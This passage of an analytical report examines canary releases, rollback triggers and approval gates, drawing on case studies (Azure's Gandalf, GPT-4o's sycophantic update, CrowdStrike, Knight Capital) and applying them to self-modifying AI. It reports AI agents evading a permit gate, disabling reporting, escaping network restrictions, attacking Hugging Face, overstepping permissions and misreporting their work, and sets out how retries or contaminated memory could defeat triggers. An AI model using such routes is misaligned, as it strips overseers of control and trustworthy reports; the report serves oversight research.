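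In one canary, the new method took about 11 seconds to detect a fault that prevented playback, and in another, about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The older method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These are selected successes at a company with an enormous number of viewers, and Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer for rarely used devices.

### Microsoft's Gandalf

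*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed observational study of such a system. The system it describes monitors releases in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where hundreds of rollouts happen every day and several often affect the same machines. A fault that follows one release may therefore come from a different release or from failing hardware.

Gandalf first detects types of fault that have become much more frequent than the previous 30 days would predict. It then counts each fault as a vote against every component updated earlier on the same machine, giving the most weight to faults that occur soon after an update. Each fault also counts as a veto, or evidence against blaming the update, for components updated within the next 72 hours, because a fault that was already occurring probably has another cause.

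Gandalf also normally rules out a suspected update unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault had received it. A classifier trained on earlier cases then decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to justify stopping the release. If so, Gandalf stops the release automatically and alerts the responsible team, which investigates and repairs the fault. A fast analysis runs every five minutes and covers the hour before and after each update. An hourly analysis looks for delayed faults over 30 days.

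Gandalf had been in use for more than 18 months when the paper appeared, and the main results come from 2018. For software on the machines that host customers' systems, it caught 155 critical failures, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Li and colleagues also report a recall of 100%, meaning only that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Recall is normally the share of all bad releases that a system catches, but this figure doesn't count missed releases that did less damage.

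Gandalf's results are easier to check for the services customers use to manage their machines. Over more than 1,200 regional deployments, it raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Its precision was therefore 94.9% (37 of 39). The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, but Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real faults, so recall in the usual sense is also 94.9%. The higher figure is close to the share of approved deployments that had no known fault. With so few faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 17%.

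One of the two misses occurred because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. The paper does not describe a systematic search for further misses, so the recall figure covers only faults that were found in some other way.

Google's engineers had a related difficulty measuring what their service achieved. They considered ignoring some failed checks at random to see what would happen, but concluded that too many other factors determine how bad an outage becomes. Instead, they studied major outages that the service could have prevented but didn't. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Both figures are the companies' own estimates,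 and neither comes from a randomized comparison.

### Automated release decisions in 2025 and 2026

At Meta, every code and configuration change now must pass automated health checks during release, and most release systems restore the previous version if a check fails. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year of improvements reduced the checks' false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and confirmed the figure to within about half a percentage point. Meta estimates recall for each check but has published no overall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks now miss more bad changes.

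*Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a deployed system that can start a rollback automatically. The system scored above 95% on a measure that combines precision and recall, but the score is based on engineers' feedback, which can't include harmful changes that nobody noticed.

Another approach is to predict, before release, which changes will cause trouble. *SENTRY* (2026), a risk model for financial institutions, flagged 22 of the 35 changes (63%) that led to major incidents, while the existing questionnaire caught about 20%. Only 22 of its 40 warnings were correct. A model like this could help decide which changes need a longer canary, but it would be a poor replacement for the canary itself.

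*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to self-modification because the changes it examines are to a model's learned parameters. The system retrains a prediction model when the data change, puts each new version through a two-stage canary and restores the old one if the canary fails. It did worse than simpler policies in some cases, contrary to the researchers' prediction. When the evaluation counted retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams, probably because the canary had delayed useful updates.

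Their measure gives every wrong prediction the same weight, so it doesn't show whether a canary is worthwhile when a few errors could do great damage. But on a stream with corrupted data, chosen to show the value of rollback, the system rolled back and still performed worse than policies that simply retrained.

Rollback is only one of several ways to end an incident, and was the remedy in 15.2% of those examined by *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). Recovery can fail even when a trigger fires correctly. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in tests of AI components for embodied agents, 79.6% of rollbacks succeeded when conditions had changed after an upgrade.

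### Harms that a trigger misses

A trigger can respond only to what it measures. For the deletion tool in the earlier example, a trigger based on the number of records deleted per run might have worked where one based on crash rates failed. Davidovič and Beyer found good health metrics surprisingly rare, even though Google's systems record vast amounts of data. Lindon and colleagues point out that the average wait for a video can stay the same while the longest waits get longer.

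Delayed harm may appear only after the canary has ended, or after a different change is already suspected. In one Azure release, a faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate fault. A later update to another component failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf incorrectly attributed the failure to that update. In another case, machines began to crash 24 to 72 hours after a release, and the slower analysis identified the right cause.

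The canary may also differ from the rest of the service, as the ten customers in the earlier example probably did. One fault at Azure appeared only late in the rollout, in a region in southern France where the release was incompatible with another component. Gandalf stopped the release after it affected three customer subscriptions, which shows why monitoring should continue after the canary.

A slow decline can go undetected if each release is compared only with the one before it. If each of 20 releases raises the harm rate by 5%, the final rate is 2.65 times the original. Detecting a single 5% increase from an initial rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 51 million requests per group, while comparing the last release with the original version would take about 83,000, or just over eight days. Operators can keep a small group on a fixed older version to make this comparison, as Lonkar's proposal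 for a fixed reference suggests. An absolute limit on the harm rate also helps.

### False alarms and repeated attempts

Each additional metric adds a chance of a false alarm. A harmless release that must pass 12 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will fail at least one 46% of the time. The problem can be much worse in practice. MongoDB's original system for detecting slowdowns had false-positive rates of up to 99%, according to *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026).

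People soon learn to ignore unreliable alarms. At Google, users of the canary system sometimes dismissed a failed canary and released a broken version. At Azure, a team insisted that the faults Gandalf had detected were unrelated to its release and had the release manager override the stop. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team then found that its change had caused the faults.

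Google's service also learns which differences are normal for each system. This reduces false alarms, but if someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal. A self-modifying agent could retry far more often than a person would. Repeated attempts can also defeat a trigger that doesn't learn. If it catches a harmful change 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the change has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. Failed attempts should therefore count against later versions of the same change.

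### Metrics that the system can influence

Gandalf's two misses show that poor reporting can accidentally prevent a trigger from firing. A self-modifying agent might also disable the reporting, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Operators should therefore keep the reporting outside the agent's control and stop the release if data are missing. Meta lets the author of each check specify what happens when data are missing, and flags checks that lack such a rule.

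Counting successes rather than only errors can provide some protection against a version that stops reporting. Netflix counts successful playback starts, so such a version would appear to be failing. If Netflix counted only errors, the same version would appear to be perfect. An agent that controlled the reports could still invent successes.

The new version can also affect the control group. Google gives the example of a user whose first request goes to the new version and whose second goes to the old one. The first answer may change what the user asks next. Self-modifying agents could interfere more directly if they shared a memory. If the new version saved bad advice there, the old version would get worse too, and a trigger that only compared the two might detect no difference. Separate memories would prevent this, and an absolute limit could detect a decline in both versions.

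### What carries over to self-modifying AI

The basic method works for any change that an operator can release to some users and not others, whoever proposed it. The required sample sizes are also the same, but they are harder to reach when changes are frequent. Google advises running only one canary at a time, to keep changes from affecting each other's results. In the example, a canary needs 18.5 days to detect a doubled harm rate, so an operator could test about 20 changes a year. If an agent modified itself every day, the operator would have to combine changes, run overlapping canaries or accept that such harms will go undetected.

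Published error rates apply less well to self-modifying AI systems. In the services described here, engineers mostly proposed and reviewed the changes before release, and Gandalf monitored more than 1,200 regional deployments with only 39 real faults, including those it missed. If 30% of an agent's 1,200 changes were harmful and the trigger missed the same share of them, about 18 would get through instead of two. The trigger could also miss a larger share, because an agent that learns from rejected changes may come to favour harmful changes that the trigger doesn't detect.

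Bad judgement is also much harder to count than crashes. Computers can report a crash automatically, as with the CrowdStrike update that disabled 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. Excessive flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, doesn't produce an error code. Someone has to judge the answers, and reviewers who assess 500 a day from each version would need about a year to reach 185,000 per version. A language model could judge them faster, but its errors could hide an increase of one harmful answer in 10,000.

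## Case reports of gates and rollbacks that failed

People proposed the changes in four of the five cases below, so those four test gates and rollback rather than self-modification. In the fifth, AI agents wrote the changes, including some to the gate itself. Most of the accounts come from the company or developer responsible, and they show what people knew at each stage and how they acted on it.

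### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches the model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In their experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found that some harness updates were unsafe only in combination.

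The offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, as in a canary release, and they seemed to like it.

The trial was probably right about what users preferred, so a larger one would only have confirmed the result. It was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model on users' ratings and then judged it partly by users' ratings. The trial was too short to show how months of flattery affect people, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

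Some expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees gave a different account to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had the relevant information but gave it less weight than the trial results. Four employees also said users in the trial were more likely to return to this version daily.

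By Sunday, OpenAI realized something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The rollback restored a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A rollback can therefore succeed technically and still leave part of the problem in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't attribute these cases to the April update, so the count doesn't measure how much lasting harm the update did in those few days.

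OpenAI then changed its approval rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some updates. The new rules would probably have stopped the April update. They may also stop good updates, and OpenAI didn't say in its account how often testers had disliked a version that turned out to be fine.

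### Anthropic, August to September 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. These faults made some answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Fix released from 4 September |
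| Wrong server setting | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code for choosing words | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

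Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canaries, missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing fault would also have been hard to see in an average because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary requests fail 20% of the time and misrouted ones 30%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 20.08%. By the standards of the earlier canary example, an operator would need about 3.1 million requests in each group to detect that rise, compared with about 8,000 if 16% were misrouted. Comparing misrouted requests directly with ordinary ones would take only about 230 of each, but nobody yet knew that routing was the problem.

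Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback, and only opened an investigation late in the month. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change, because such changes were routine.

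The third fault resembles the masked deletions described earlier. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable word sometimes went missing and added a workaround. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. That fault appeared only with certain combinations of model configuration and batch size (the number of requests processed together), and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. A test that removed the workaround would have found the fault only if it used one of those combinations.

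Anthropic took eight to 30 days to start reversing each fault. On 12 September, it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. The reversals improved later answers but could not correct work that people had already done with the poor ones. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on the live service.

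A similar problem occurred the following spring, this time in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, but users disliked the result, and the company reversed the change after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, the program went on discarding reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed this after 15 days.
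- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. This had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug in the second change. An unrelated experiment had hidden the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic found the harm from the third change by removing lines of the instructions one at a time, much like the removal tests described earlier. It now promises gradual releases and longer observation for any change that might make the model less capable.

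### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a configuration update for detecting new kinds of attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

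CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of file whose written definition listed 21 inputs, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch had gone unnoticed since February because earlier files and tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value, which made the software read past the end of its list of inputs and crash Windows.

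CrowdStrike's automatic validator approved the file because it matched the written definition, which specified 21 inputs. A mathematical proof based on that definition would have led to the same mistake. Running the new file in the actual software could have exposed the fault, but the company had stress-tested this type of file only once, in March, with a sample that accepted any value.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company also relied on the success of four earlier releases of this type. These releases weren't typical, because none of them used the 21st input. Even if they had been, four successes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

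CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the configuration files, which the company wanted to deliver quickly in response to new threats. A canary release would very probably have worked, since the harm was immediate, easy to measure and likely on any machine that received the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files and added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of its list.

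CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but the others had already saved it to disk. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. In its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, CrowdStrike advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired connection for speed. If a machine crashed again, someone had to start it in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand. In *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike warned that encrypted machines might also need a recovery key.

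Automated repair methods became available three days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and by 29 July the number of connected Windows machines was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did was lower. Repairing individual machines took days, even though the central rollback took little more than an hour.

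### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million because of a faulty software release on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the main account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. Its new code for routing orders reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The flag had previously activated a function called Power Peg, which split a large order into many small ones. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

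From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The staged release probably had little chance of revealing the mistake, because the programme that would use the flag had not yet begun.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

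Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders, so trading continued. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

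Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. New orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight. The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss this step caused.

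The old version had run safely for years only because no orders carried the flag, so returning to it was unsafe once they did. Luo and colleagues' advice on compatible versions addresses this danger. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders even if nobody knew the cause, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that.

Rollback also couldn't cancel completed trades. These had moved some stock prices by more than 10%, so other traders had bought or sold at distorted prices. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

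Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### A permit gate for AI coding agents, April 2026

The most recent case comes from a single developer's small social app for following live concerts. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate he built to control the AI agents writing the app's code. Each proposed change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence such as passing tests.

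One agent added a heart animation to the live chat. The change had a valid permit and passed its tests, but it broke a component used by nearly every page. The component crashed as soon as loading finished, and the tests had checked the page only during loading. Meiklejohn discovered the fault during a concert, when every page of the app was blank.

Undoing a change normally meant proposing its reversal as another change, which would also have needed a permit and a full test run. Meiklejohn didn't want to wait ten minutes during a live event, so he bypassed the gate and restored an earlier version directly through the hosting service, undoing three releases. His account mentions no damage beyond the interruption. He has since added a test that fails if a page crashes in this way.

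This case comes closest to self-modification. In the preceding weeks, agents had skipped, broken or evaded the permit nine times, and Claude wrote most of the ten fixes. Some added sentences to the agents' own instruction file, which is part of their harness, and others provided scripts that an agent could neglect to install. One fix rejected any submission with unsaved changes, but another step rewrote the evidence file at every submission, so for a time no change could pass. Meiklejohn approved the fixes and admits that he had treated a sentence in a file as a real constraint. His approval was not independent because he shared the agents' mistake.

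### What the five failures have in common

| Case | Warning before or during the release | Time until withdrawal or stop | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Testers' unease | 4 days | An earlier version that was also sycophantic |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Users' complaints | 8 to 30 days | Work based on poor answers |
| CrowdStrike | None reported | 78 minutes | Crashed machines |
| Knight Capital | 97 e-mails and a breached limit | About 45 minutes | Losses of over $460 million |
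| Meiklejohn | None reported | Not reported | An interrupted service |

Staged release would probably have prevented only the CrowdStrike failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Knight all tried their changes on a small scale first. But OpenAI's trial measured whether users liked the model, Anthropic's checks were not sensitive enough, and Knight's servers had not yet received the orders that would cause the fault. A stage provides evidence only if the harm can occur during it and someone measures that harm.

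The two failures that drew the fastest responses did enormous damage. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so even a response within five minutes could have been very expensive. An automatic limit on its positions would have helped more than better diagnosis. Anthropic, where quality declined gradually, had a greater need for a measurement that could distinguish a fault from normal variation.

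Three of the cases also show that rollbacks need testing as much as changes do. OpenAI returned to a flawed version, Knight returned to one that no longer suited the incoming orders, and Meiklejohn's normal route was too slow. Operators could prepare an emergency route that restores only recently tested versions, and a separate way to stop the system entirely. For a self-modifying system, people should control the emergency route, because an agent that could install new changes through it could bypass the gate.

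Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 e-mails would be a weak signal if staff received hundreds of similar messages on an ordinary day, and the SEC does not report how many they usually received. The causes of the failures are well supported in most cases because engineers could examine the code, but OpenAI describes its explanation of the sycophancy as an early assessment.

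These reports can't show how often gates fail. Companies tend to explain failures that many outsiders have noticed, and nobody writes a report about harm that went undetected. Companies also usually don't say how many changes they made in total. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. If the April update was one of them and the only failure, the failure rate was one in five, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. If the March version was another of the five and also counts as a failure, the rate doubles. Even this wide interval is misleading, because OpenAI published the total only after an update had failed. To estimate the failure rate, an operator would have to record every change and search for harm as carefully after releases that drew no complaints as after those that did.

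## Approval and pauses at companies whose models write their own code

At some AI companies, a model now writes most of the code, including code that helps build its successors, and employees decide what to keep. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks that increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. The codebase includes the claude.ai service, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of the code for training new models comes from Claude.

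An index that Anthropic published in September 2026 measures research more directly. By that index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced all of these figures itself, and its own models made the index's ratings. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that outsiders rely almost entirely on companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures to learn about such automation.

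People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In April 2026 the company described a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents did not control the gate. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

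According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI denies that fully autonomous self-improvement is happening and argues that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

### Human review as a gate

If a model writes code faster than people can read it, human review either slows the work down or becomes less thorough. Anthropic reports that review has already become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but Anthropic doesn't give the rate of false alarms. Human engineers wrote the code in that test, and Claude may catch a smaller share of the bugs in its own code because related models tend to make the same errors.

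*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

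| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer therefore reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went through without human review.

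He and his colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. That rate is weak evidence of quality, because it measures how often the gate accepts a change, not whether it was right to. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change also stayed about the same. But this share can stay the same while faults increase, because a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and people notice and revert half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and people notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the faulty changes left in place have tripled, from 2% of all changes to 6%.

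The data don't show that this happened at the company, but it is plausible because fewer people were reading the code. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Developers who merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow up within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they could have missed slower damage.

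The study covers one company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Humans reviewed pull requests with traces of AI about eight percentage points less often than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% among repositories active throughout the period. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents explain at most part of the difference from other developers.

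Review can also be weakest for the changes that most need it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### A model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

Staged approval can limit the damage when tests and reviewers miss something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this approach for a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff. It withdrew access after the model behaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered, such as working around restrictions on its actions.

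Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session until the user has checked it. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

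The small first stage worked much as it should have, but the evidence for the new safeguards is weaker. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or misses, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI had also used incidents from the same period of use to shape the safeguards, so the replays were not an independent test. One of the misses that OpenAI called minor was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

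Limited access also failed to keep every effect inside the company. In one case, the model published a result it had been told to share only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already read it, and six later record entries in the same public contest cite it.

### The pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model the same day.

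In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even if the company has no plans to release it. Because OpenAI wrote this rule before it knew which model the rule would delay, the pause is better evidence of a working gate than a decision invented for the occasion would be. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group recommends what is sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership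 can reject its advice.

During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and expanded its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Before starting that run, it wanted smaller runs to show how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked, and to provide more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it did what people intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run resumed on 28 August.

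OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its new monitoring system flags a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An hour is a great improvement on a week, but only for behaviour that the system flags. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

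Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company later delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incident.

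In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The August measures had evidently not been enough. By December, OpenAI was referring to the pause in the past tense and citing it as a safety decision that had hurt it competitively.

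A few days after announcing the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the candidate was less honest with users than the incumbent, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI thus withheld a candidate because of its behaviour, which it had failed to do with the GPT-4o update in 2025. The decision stopped only this version, as OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base model.

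OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, the cancellation served both safety and the company's commercial interest. The training pauses are a harder test of the company's gates, because they delayed work it wanted to continue.

### Safety cases and conditional pauses

OpenAI has since proposed a gate before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases,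 but OpenAI treats them as a distant goal and admits that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

- The training team writes a safety case that covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
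- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect at once.

This is a stronger gate than an advisory group whose advice leadership can reject. The automatic pause also works like a rollback trigger. The dissent report could help with shared blind spots, though its author and all the reviewers work for the same company. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines.

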